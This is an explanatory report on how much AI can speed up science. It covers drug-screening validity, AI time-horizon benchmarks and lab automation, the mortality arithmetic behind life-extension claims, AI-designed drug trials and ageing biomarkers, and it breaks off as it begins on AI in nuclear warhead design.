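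Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in patients, the correlation is 0.4, and the company keeps the top one in 1,000. In the model, about 14 per cent of those kept would work. Screening ten times as many and keeping the top one in 10,000 raises this to about 21 per cent. Improving the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 raises it to about 23 per cent without any extra screening. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, an improvement of 0.1, which many drug researchers would dismiss as noise, helped more than a tenfold increase in screening, and that it could sometimes offset a hundredfold one.

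One hypothesis is that drug research became less efficient because it used up its best tests. A good test for a disease tends to lead to a good treatment, after which researchers move on to diseases with worse tests. This is difficult to confirm because researchers can seldom measure a test's validity until many drugs have succeeded or failed in patients.

If the model is right, AI that only generates more candidates is the modern equivalent of faster screening, and AI that predicts what will happen in a patient or a finished weapon would be much more valuable. But an AI system trained on the results of a poor laboratory test may only learn to predict that test. In Scannell and Bosley's calculations, adding a second check that agrees closely with the first but poorly with the final outcome can even reduce the share of good candidates. In the same calculations, extra screening helps most when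 the test is good, so a programme that used AI to improve its tests would also get more out of its AI-generated candidates.

### Where a computer can check the answer

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took a few hours to solve a problem he had worked on for weeks. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, as Jeannot recounts. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks,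 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Automatic checking speeds up both the research and the development of the AI itself. In reinforcement learning, developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it for each correct answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

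The best-known measure of this progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

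The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

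Ordinary work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of the harder programming tasks in one category.

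Models are weaker still where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This makes it less likely that AI will soon choose a research programme's direction, but AI could still do much of the work once people have chosen it.

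A long time horizon indicates which tasks AI might take over, but the speed-up depends on how much of a project consists of such tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the gain on a single task, which was to make an AI training program run faster. People using a newer model took about 4.4 hours of work to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

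The best evidence on how much AI speeds up a whole field concerns AI research itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised a METR study of Anthropic that found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the reasoning.

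If the estimate is right, it counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argued that AI research had roughly doubled its speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which some economists would not have expected, though a shortage could still come later. However, AI research is unusually easy to speed up because its experiments run on computers. A biologist who doubles the number of ageing experiments may need twice as many mice, and each experiment will still take as long as the mice take to age.

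### Where the answer is in a laboratory

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. On a 45-hour week, that would be a speed-up of about 1.2 times. But 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Peter Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Scientific American).

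Of the scientists who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. Surveys of this kind are weak evidence about the size of the gain. The organisers of this one, who included Google and its AI company DeepMind, recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower, though the tools have improved greatly since then.

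Some robotic experiments have produced firmer results. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo connected the GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory and used it to work on making proteins without living cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a 40 per cent reduction in production cost. The problem suited the method because a robot could mix many recipes and measure the results. James Zou, who develops automated research systems at Stanford University, told Hall that so far laboratories can automate mostly just some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

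Google's attempt to automate laboratory work shows why physical tests still matter. Its AI agents designed molecules, had a robot test them and used the results to plan the next round. To avoid accidents, the software tracked the robot's arm, the liquids and the supplies in a digital twin of the workbench. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that the system at one point seemed to have found better molecules for recognising the protein myoglobin, but control experiments showed that they did not really recognise it. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Without the controls, it could have spent many rounds building on a false result. Google still calls the system a prototype, and scientists supervise the robot.

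Choosing the next experiment remains difficult for AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI models on 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The models received the evidence available at the time and were asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best models met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria, though one took five minutes per task and the other 35. A one-sentence hint often showed that a model had the relevant knowledge but had not used it, so better training might help a good deal. The criteria were based on what each laboratory decided, which may not always have been the best choice.

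No one has yet properly measured how much AI speeds up laboratory projects from start to finish. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that seemed to come close, claiming that AI had helped a company's scientists discover 44 per cent more materials. An editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) records that MIT reviewed the work and declared in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

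### Compression or slow diffusion

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known optimistic forecast in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, biology and medicine would make the progress that would take human researchers 50 to 100 years. He meant systems more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, working in very large numbers. He thought they could arrive as early as 2026.

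Amodei accepts that cells grow at their own pace and that trials take time. But he argues that progress in biology depends heavily on a few broadly useful discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that many more brilliant researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. Some of these discoveries would be better ways to measure and test, which would also shorten the slow physical stages. He adds that many trials are long because the drugs barely work, and that stronger effects take less time to detect. He suggests that lifespans could reach 150, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. However, much of that increase came from preventing deaths in childhood, which is a different problem from slowing old age.

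If research still needed the same steps, compressing it tenfold would require AI to speed up steps that take at least 90 per cent of the time, even if AI made them instant. If AI made those steps 20 times faster, they would have to account for about 95 per cent of the time. Amodei's tenfold compression therefore depends on AI speeding up most of the physical work or making much of it unnecessary. Agrawal and colleagues add that heads of AI companies may be too optimistic, and that optimism helps them raise money.

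Amodei's later statements have been more about risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal would make little sense unless he still expected very rapid progress in AI, but it is not evidence about the pace of progress in biology.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and the slow process of people and institutions changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan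 and Kapoor expect AI to spread over a similar period, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

They applied the argument to research in a later essay, *Could AI slow science?* (2025), and pointed out that the number of papers has grown enormously without matching growth in progress. If writing papers was never the bottleneck, AI that writes more of them could make matters worse by burying good ideas. When METR published its new results in November 2026, Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said he was not surprised that models did poorly on them, according to Newsroom America. Their account fits AI research less well, because the two-fold acceleration there, if it is real, came within about a year. They could reply that AI companies adopt their own products far faster than a hospital or a weapons factory would adopt AI.

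The most useful evidence on this disagreement would be how long whole projects take, from the first idea to a result that has passed its physical tests, compared with similar projects that use little AI. If Amodei is right, this time will fall sharply as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right if backlogs of untested ideas keep growing while finished results arrive at the old rate. Another mathematical proof or a longer time horizon would not settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept that AI will become extremely good at work on computers.

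Success rates in late tests would be nearly as informative. If candidates chosen with AI passed twice as often as others aimed at equally hard problems, the gain would be in quality as well as speed. The problems must be equally hard because a team can raise its success rate by choosing easier ones. A third sign would be early tests, developed with AI, that predicted the final outcome much better than existing ones.

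The evidence may take years to arrive. If powerful AI came in 2026, the deadline for Amodei's forecast would fall between 2031 and 2036, and a supporter could push it back by arguing that AI was not yet powerful enough. Genesis could provide some evidence sooner if the Department of Energy recorded how long each project stage takes, how long it took before the team adopted AI, and what share of designs pass their physical tests.

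## Using AI to extend life, and proving that it worked

The slowest stage of a project to slow ageing will probably be proving that people who take a drug live longer or stay well longer. How powerful the drug would have to be depends on how death rates rise with age.

### The arithmetic of death rates

From about the age of 40, a person's mortality rate, the chance of dying within a short period, grows exponentially. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed the pattern in 1825. If m(x) is the mortality rate at age x, then

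m(x) = a · e^(bx)

Here *a* sets the general level of risk and *b* sets how fast the risk grows with age. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the formula to American men in 2010–2019 and gets a *b* of about 0.085. Sorci and Faivre (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death*, found that deaths from heart disease and cancer in 12 high-income countries rose by about 10 per cent with each year of age. A reasonable round figure for *b* is 0.09.

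Suppose a treatment halved the mortality rate at every age. Someone aged x would then have the rate that people *d* years younger have today:

½ · a · e^(bx) = a · e^(b(x − d))

Dividing both sides by a · e^(bx) gives ½ = e^(−bd), so d = ln 2 / b = 0.693 / 0.09 ≈ 7.7 years. Halving everyone's risk of death would be an enormous medical achievement, but it would add less than eight years to life.

Each further halving of death rates adds 7.7 years. To raise life expectancy by 70 years, from 80 to 150, death rates would have to fall by a factor of e^(0.09 × 70), or about 545. An 80-year-old would need the death rate that the formula gives for a 10-year-old. The factor depends heavily on *b*. It is 384 if *b* is 0.085 and about 1,100 if *b* is 0.10, but even the lower figure is far beyond anything medicine has achieved for adults.

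After the age of 80 or so, recorded death rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes this at least partly to bad records. Even a real slowdown would not help much. If the annual risk of death stayed at 50 per cent from the age of 110, a 110-year-old's chance of reaching 150 would be one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion.

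### Curing diseases or slowing ageing

The formula also shows why curing a major disease adds so little to life expectancy. If a disease causes a share *s* of deaths at every age, curing it adds −ln(1 − s) / b years, which is 3.2 years when *s* is a quarter. Even preventing nine in ten deaths from all causes would add only about 26 years. Estimates from death records are similar for curing a single disease. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* estimates that eliminating cancer in Japan in 1995 would have added 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women.

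A treatment that slowed ageing would instead lower *b*. The table shows the formula's results for men who start treatment at different ages, using the values for American men.

| Average age at death | Treated from 40 | Treated from 60 | Treated from 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 80 | 83 | 85 |
| Death rate halved | 88 | 89 | 91 |
| Ageing at half speed | 105 | 93 | 91 |

Ageing at half speed would give a man of 40 an extra 25 years of life, about three times as much as halving his death rate. Ageing a tenth more slowly would give him about three years, roughly as much as eliminating cancer. But for men of his age to live to 150 on average, they would have to age about four and a half times more slowly for the rest of their lives.

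Halving a man's rate of ageing from age 70 adds less than six years to his life, because most of the damage has already happened. Presidents in their seventies would therefore gain little from a treatment that only slows ageing, and would need one that reverses it.

There is no sign that medicine has lowered *b* so far. Sorci and Faivre compared the spread of ages at death in 1955 and 2020 and found that it had narrowed almost entirely because fewer people died young. Changes in the rate of ageing contributed little or nothing.

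Slower ageing would not abolish disease either. *Tragedy and delight* points out that long-lived laboratory animals still die of the diseases of old age, only later. Their lifetime risk of cancer may hardly change, although their risk at any given age is lower. Blagosklonny (2021) argued in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that treating diseases one by one lengthens the time people spend ill, whereas treatments for ageing in animals postpone illness.

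### The case against radical life extension

In October 2024 S. Jay Olshansky, who studies public health at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* that radical life extension is implausible this century. They defined it as a rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per year, the pace in rich countries for much of the twentieth century. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, as well as Hong Kong and the United States. Improvement had slowed everywhere except Hong Kong and South Korea, whose large gains had come late, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

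Few of today's children can expect to live to 100. In Hong Kong, where the chance was highest, researchers put it at 12.8 per cent for girls and 4.4 per cent for boys born in 2019. The American figures were 3.1 and 1.3 per cent. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024) reports that the researchers thought it optimistic to expect 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men to reach 100 in most countries this century, unless someone develops drugs that slow ageing.

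They also calculated what it would take to raise life expectancy further. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on a longevity news site, gives two examples. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require death rates to fall by 9.5 per cent. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a fall of 20.3 per cent. Gompertz's formula gives 8.6 per cent for any one-year gain, which is close to the men's figure but does not explain the women's. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing most of the major causes of death.

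Other demographers have since reached a similar result with a different method. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) grouped people in 23 rich countries by year of birth and used six methods to forecast how long they would live. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast rise was only 0.22 to 0.29 years, and no group was forecast to reach an average of 100.

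When tested on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans were already known, several of these methods predicted lifespans that were too short. For most of the methods, though, the error was too small to explain the whole slowdown.

The source of the slowdown matters more for a programme on ageing. In Switzerland, children under five accounted for 54 per cent of the slowdown and people over 60 for 5 per cent. Rich countries now have few child deaths left to prevent. That is a good reason not to project the twentieth-century trend forward, but it is not evidence about how far medicine could slow ageing in a 60-year-old.

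Olshansky's critics mostly accept his data. Aubrey de Grey, a longtime advocate of extreme life extension, agreed that large gains will need a breakthrough against ageing, but complained that the paper's title calls such breakthroughs implausible without giving a reason. The biologist Steven Austad called the work compelling as an account of the recent past. But he has had a bet with Olshansky since 2000 that the first person to reach 150 has already been born, and he said the paper did not change his mind. The paper concedes that its limits "are not brick walls for longevity".

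The data describe a world without treatments for ageing, so we cannot use them to predict whether such treatments will arrive. We can use them to estimate how much difference one would make. The formula for American men gives a 40-year-old about a 3.6 per cent chance of reaching 100. If he aged a tenth more slowly, the chance would be 11 per cent, more than twice Olshansky's optimistic ceiling for men. A state that promises lives of 150 years is therefore relying entirely on a kind of treatment that nobody has yet shown to work in people.

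De Grey also argues in *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) that a modest success could lead to much larger ones, and that people kept alive by the first treatments would live to receive the next. This is possible, but no such treatment exists yet, and each new one would have to arrive before the benefit of the last ran out.

### Treatments for ageing in 2026

The most effective single drug so far in the American mouse-testing programme is rapamycin, which doctors use to suppress the immune system. According to Austad and colleagues, it lengthened median lifespan by 23 per cent in males and 26 per cent in females in tests at three separate sites. Adding acarbose, a diabetes drug, raised the gain in males to 29 per cent. Rapamycin gave nearly the full benefit even when the mice started it well into middle age. This result is more encouraging than the arithmetic for late starters, and suggests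 that some of the risk of old age is reversible, at least in mice.

Treated mice had fewer age-related changes in the heart, liver and tendons, which suggests that rapamycin does more than prevent cancer, the cause of death in about 80 per cent of these mice.

The gains may not carry over to people. Nine of the 14 successful treatments worked only in males. One, canagliflozin, shortened the lives of females that began taking it late in life. Calorie restriction reliably lengthens life in mice, but it did so in only one of two long studies in rhesus monkeys. A trial of rapamycin now under way in pet dogs is large enough to have a good chance of detecting a 9 per cent change in lifespan.

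The evidence in people is much weaker. *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice* (Pinnelli, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to August 2026 and found no drug with definitive evidence of extending life in healthy people. The drugs it covered included rapamycin, metformin and senolytics, which are drugs meant to kill worn-out cells that no longer divide. Small trials suggest that senolytics reach their target, but several larger trials have not yet reported whether patients function better. The evidence for exercise, sleep and not smoking is far stronger.

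The most ambitious treatment now in human trials tries to reverse ageing in cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. That would be disastrous inside a working organ, so researchers use three of the genes briefly, hoping to make the cell younger without changing its type. The American company Life Biosciences puts the three genes into a gene therapy, ER-100, which doctors inject into the eye. A co-founder of the company, David Sinclair, also co-wrote the trillion-dollar estimates of what slower ageing would be worth. US regulators cleared the trial in January 2026, according to the personal newsletter *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (Griffin, 2026). In June, *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported that doctors had treated the first participant.

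The first results came in October. The Biotech Times' *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma* (2026), an article based on the company's announcement, reports that three people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, tolerated the lowest dose well and showed signs of a change in their field of vision. The headline of Park's *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (2026) is suitably cautious. Results on eye tests vary from visit to visit, and people often improve with practice, so three patients cannot show that the treatment works. If it does work, it will have helped one part of the eye. Reaching every organ would be much harder, and cells that go too far back towards the stem-cell state can become cancerous.

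AI contributed little to the discovery of any of these treatments. Doctors were using rapamycin and metformin long before modern AI, and Yamanaka found his genes through laboratory experiments. AI may contribute more in future, but Austad and colleagues see the shortage of successful examples to train on as a basic obstacle. A developer can train a model to recognise cats by using many pictures of cats, but very few drugs are known to lengthen the lives of mice, and none are known to slow ageing in people.

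One recent study found a partial way round this. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on 1,051 measurements from the blood of mice that had received life-extending treatments. They left out each treatment in turn and used the model to predict its effect. In males, it correctly predicted longer lives for all five treatments. Nobody has yet checked whether it can identify drugs that do not work, which matters because about 85 per cent of the candidates in the mouse programme fail their first test.

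Even a perfect model would save relatively little money. A lifespan study in mice costs $100,000 to $300,000, so at the current success rate it costs one or two million dollars to find a treatment that works in mice, while a single human trial costs tens of millions. AI could help more by saving time, since each mouse study takes three to four years.

### An AI-designed drug in trials

Rentosertib, a drug from the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine, is the best test so far of AI's contribution. The project is private, but it shows what a government could expect from the same methods. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. Insilico used AI to identify a protein called TNIK as a target and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical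 models* reports that getting from target to candidate drug took roughly 18 months.

Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, enrolled 78 healthy volunteers. Phase 2a was the first to test the drug in patients. From June 2023, doctors in China gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was getting which treatment. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease progresses.

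| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |

These figures come from *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account of the trial. The difference between the groups is about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from the two intervals puts it between just below zero and about 245 ml. The measurement is also noisy. In two patients, the readings before treatment differed by more than 600 ml, five times the drug's apparent effect. Testing three doses also gave three chances for one to look good by luck. The result justified a larger trial, but a review published in October 2026, *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, still treats the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed.

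Insilico Medicine announced the start of the larger trial in July 2026, in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, and the first dose in September. The company calls it the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The trial will compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, according to a summary of the company's stock-exchange notice by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药*, 2026). The main outcome is how fast lung capacity declines over the year.

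If each centre recruits at the same rate as in phase 2a, enrolment will take about 19 months, and the last patient will finish in spring 2029. Finding a candidate took a year and a half, while the period from the first phase 2a patient to the last phase 3 patient would be almost six years. Insilico reports that it now needs 13 months on average to find a candidate, compared with two and a half to four years elsewhere in the industry. The difference would shorten a 15-year development process by 10 to 20 per cent.

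Another drug is closer to approval, but it is less clear that AI discovered it. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is under review in the United States, with a decision due in mid-March 2027. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35 per cent of patients after 16 weeks, against 14 per cent for a rival drug, Sotyktu (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

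Supporters of AI often count zasocitinib as a success. Nimbus Therapeutics developed the drug with Schrödinger's software, and Takeda later bought it. The software mainly used physics simulations to estimate how tightly a molecule would bind to a protein, supplemented by machine learning. The drug counts as AI-discovered if AI includes all computer-aided design, but probably not if the term is limited to models trained on data. Under either definition, AI did not find the target. Sotyktu, which went on sale in 2022, acts on the same protein. Approval of zasocitinib would be good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but that is easier than finding out what to target in ageing.

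### Whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often

Two older sets of figures allow a rough comparison of AI-discovered drugs with others. The American trade group BIO counted how often drugs of all kinds passed each clinical trial phase between 2011 and 2020. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished a phase by the end of 2023.

| Stage | What it tests | All drugs, 2011–2020 | AI-discovered, to 2023 |
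|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose | 52% | 21 of 24 |
| Phase 2 | First signs of benefit in patients | 29% | 4 of 10 |
| Phase 3 | Benefit in a large comparison | 58% | No figure |
| Review | Approval by regulators | 91% | No figure |

Multiplying the rates for all drugs gives a 7.9 per cent chance of getting from phase 1 to approval. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 21 in 24 and changed nothing else, the overall chance would be about 13 per cent. That increase would be valuable, but the estimate may be too high, because more drugs will fail later if the extra ones that pass phase 1 are weak.

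The phase 2 success rate matters most, because phase 2 trials are where a wrong theory of the disease usually shows up, but the figure is almost useless so far because the sample is so small. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. Bilodeau, in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (July 2026), still found that few AI drugs had reached trials and that their early advantage might not last. A drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI got no further than an early trial.

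This pattern fits Scannell and Bosley's argument about predictive validity. AI can learn from large datasets which molecules dissolve, reach the bloodstream and do not poison the liver. It has much less data on which proteins drive disease in people, and even less on which drive ageing.

### Measuring ageing without waiting

Rentosertib's trial can finish in under three years because patients' lungs fail quickly and doctors can measure the decline. A trial of a drug for ageing has no outcome that is as quick to change and as easy to measure. If a drug immediately halved the death rate of 70-year-old American men, a five-year trial that gave it to half the participants would need fewer than 700 men to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect on deaths.

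If the treatment instead halved the speed of ageing, the benefit would build up gradually. The treated group would have only about 10 per cent fewer deaths after five years, and the trial would need about 20,000 men. An ordinary trial could therefore fail to detect a treatment for ageing more powerful than any yet demonstrated.

Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting illnesses as well as deaths. American scientists have proposed a trial of the diabetes drug metformin that would track when participants first develop any of several common diseases of old age. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed to the approach. The trial would cost about $50 million, and nobody has paid for it in nearly a decade. Metformin is off patent and costs little more than aspirin, so a company could not earn the money back.

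The quickest option is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Blood pressure is a good one because lowering it prevents strokes. Other surrogates have failed badly. In the late 1980s, American doctors tested drugs for irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign after a heart attack. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

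The best-known surrogates for ageing are epigenetic clocks. Small chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA, and their pattern changes with age. Developers train a statistical model, usually with machine learning, to estimate a person's age from this pattern. Newer clocks instead predict the risk of death or the speed of decline. These clocks are probably AI's largest contribution to the study of human ageing so far.

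A clock has to pass three tests before it can replace survival as the outcome measured in a trial. First, its reading must predict who will die or fall ill, and the better clocks do this for large groups of people. Second, a treatment must be able to change the reading. Third, when a treatment lowers the reading, people must live longer or stay healthier as a result. No clock has passed the third test, because researchers have no proven treatment for human ageing to check it against. Pinnelli and colleagues therefore warn that a lower reading is not the same as rejuvenation.

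Clocks have also failed simpler checks. In 2022 Higgins-Chen and colleagues found that testing the same blood sample twice could give ages up to nine years apart, though they also found a way to reduce the error. In 2023 Waziry and colleagues tested clocks on blood from 220 people in a two-year trial of eating less. One clock showed ageing slowing by 2 to 3 per cent and two others showed no clear change, so a programme that could choose its clock after seeing the results could have announced a success.

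As with other poor tests, AI may find drugs that improve an ageing clock's reading without slowing ageing. Dyeing grey hair similarly hides a reliable sign of age without making anyone younger.

Austad and colleagues think researchers should look for a "speedometer" of ageing instead of building clocks. They compare a clock to a car's odometer, which has to be read twice, some time apart, to work out the car's speed. A speedometer would be a measurement that differs between slow-ageing and normal animals at a single moment. They have 12 candidates, all from slow-ageing mice. If these work, a mouse test would take about a quarter of the time and cost about a twentieth as much.

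So far, most of the evidence comes from one group of laboratories and one stock of mice, and only two of the published candidate indicators can be measured in blood plasma. One proposal for finding similar indicators in people is to take blood from several hundred healthy adults aged about 55 or 60 and test them again ten years later. A study that began today would report in the late 2030s.

### The PROSPR programme

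In February 2026 the US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, awarded seven teams contracts worth up to $144 million over five years under a programme called PROSPR. The agency wants trials that last one to three years instead of decades. The programme is state-directed and has the fairly modest aim of extending healthspan, the years a person lives in good health. The contracts depend on meeting research milestones, so ARPA-H can stop paying a team that falls behind.

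A team led by Stanford University will combine existing health records with measurements from wrist-worn monitors to produce a single score, meant to predict death, disease and hospital stays over the next 20 years. The team can test the score without waiting 20 years by using records of people whom doctors examined long ago. Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere are re-examining completed trials of drugs such as metformin and rapamycin to see which measurements changed. Three companies and a team at the University of Rochester will each test a compound of their own choosing.

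A team led by the University of Texas in San Antonio plans the most direct test, a phase 3 trial of rapamycin, the weight-loss drug semaglutide and an SGLT2 inhibitor (a type of diabetes drug) in healthy people in their sixties. Leslie (2026), in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*, reports that the trial will measure decline in physical and mental functioning. That is a better measure than an ageing clock, because people care about being able to walk and think clearly, however long they live.

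The trial is also meant to show regulators how to approve a drug for ageing, which the FDA does not treat as a disease. According to ARPA-H's *PROSPR*, experts convened by the agency have advised the FDA on using "intrinsic capacity", a combined measure of physical and mental abilities, as an outcome.

The agency's award announcement does not mention AI. Building a health score from large datasets usually involves machine learning, but it is unknown how much of the $144 million will pay for it.

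Some researchers doubt that any surrogate will be enough. Barzilai (2026), in *Healthy life extension*, wrote that claims to modify ageing should rest on hard outcomes in mammals rather than on more biomarkers. PROSPR partly addresses this concern by measuring how people function, but three years of better functioning would not prove that a drug slows ageing. For example, semaglutide could help people in their sixties walk further because they had lost weight.

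### What a government could show by 2030

By the end of 2030, a well-run programme could show that a drug helps people in their sixties stay fitter for a year or two. If rentosertib or a similar drug succeeds, it could also show that an AI-designed drug slows one disease of old age. It could have early evidence on whether reprogramming improves damaged eyes, and a health score that predicts illness accurately when tested on old records. A government could honestly announce all of these as achievements.

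A state AI programme could not show by 2030 that a treatment makes people live longer, unless the effect on deaths was very large and immediate. A trial that began in early 2027 and followed 20,000 people for five years each would report in 2032 at the earliest. National life expectancy could well rise by 2030, and Russia has a target for that, but better treatment of heart disease or less drinking would have the same effect on the statistics.

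A lifespan of 150 is further off still. The longest life on record is 122 years, so even someone who turned 122 today could not reach 150 until 2054. Until then, any claim that people will live to 150 can only be a forecast based on death rates at younger ages. A treatment that put people on course for an average lifespan of 150 would have to cut death rates among 70- and 80-year-olds to a tiny fraction of the usual level, and a trial of a few hundred people would show that within a few years.

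One advantage governments have over companies is that they can pay for trials that will never make a profit. The metformin trial would cost about 1 per cent of the $5 billion the White House has announced for Genesis, and it needs no advance in AI.

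## Designing weapons with AI, and what follows the design

Weapons designers usually learn much sooner than researchers on ageing whether their work has succeeded, because they can fire a missile and see whether it hits. Nuclear warheads are an exception. The United States has not exploded one since 1992, so its scientists have to show without a test explosion that a new warhead would work. The country then has to build the warhead, and its factories for several essential parts are years behind schedule.

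### From concept to deployment

A warhead begins with a military requirement. NNSA's three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, compare possible designs and develop one of them. Four production sites make and assemble the parts, and a site in Nevada hosts specialised experiments. About 59,000 contractor employees work at these eight sites, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

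| Stage | What happens | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The armed forces state a need and the laboratories compare options | Searching old designs and test records |
| Simulation | Supercomputers model how a design would behave | Estimating results quickly; setting up and running simulations |
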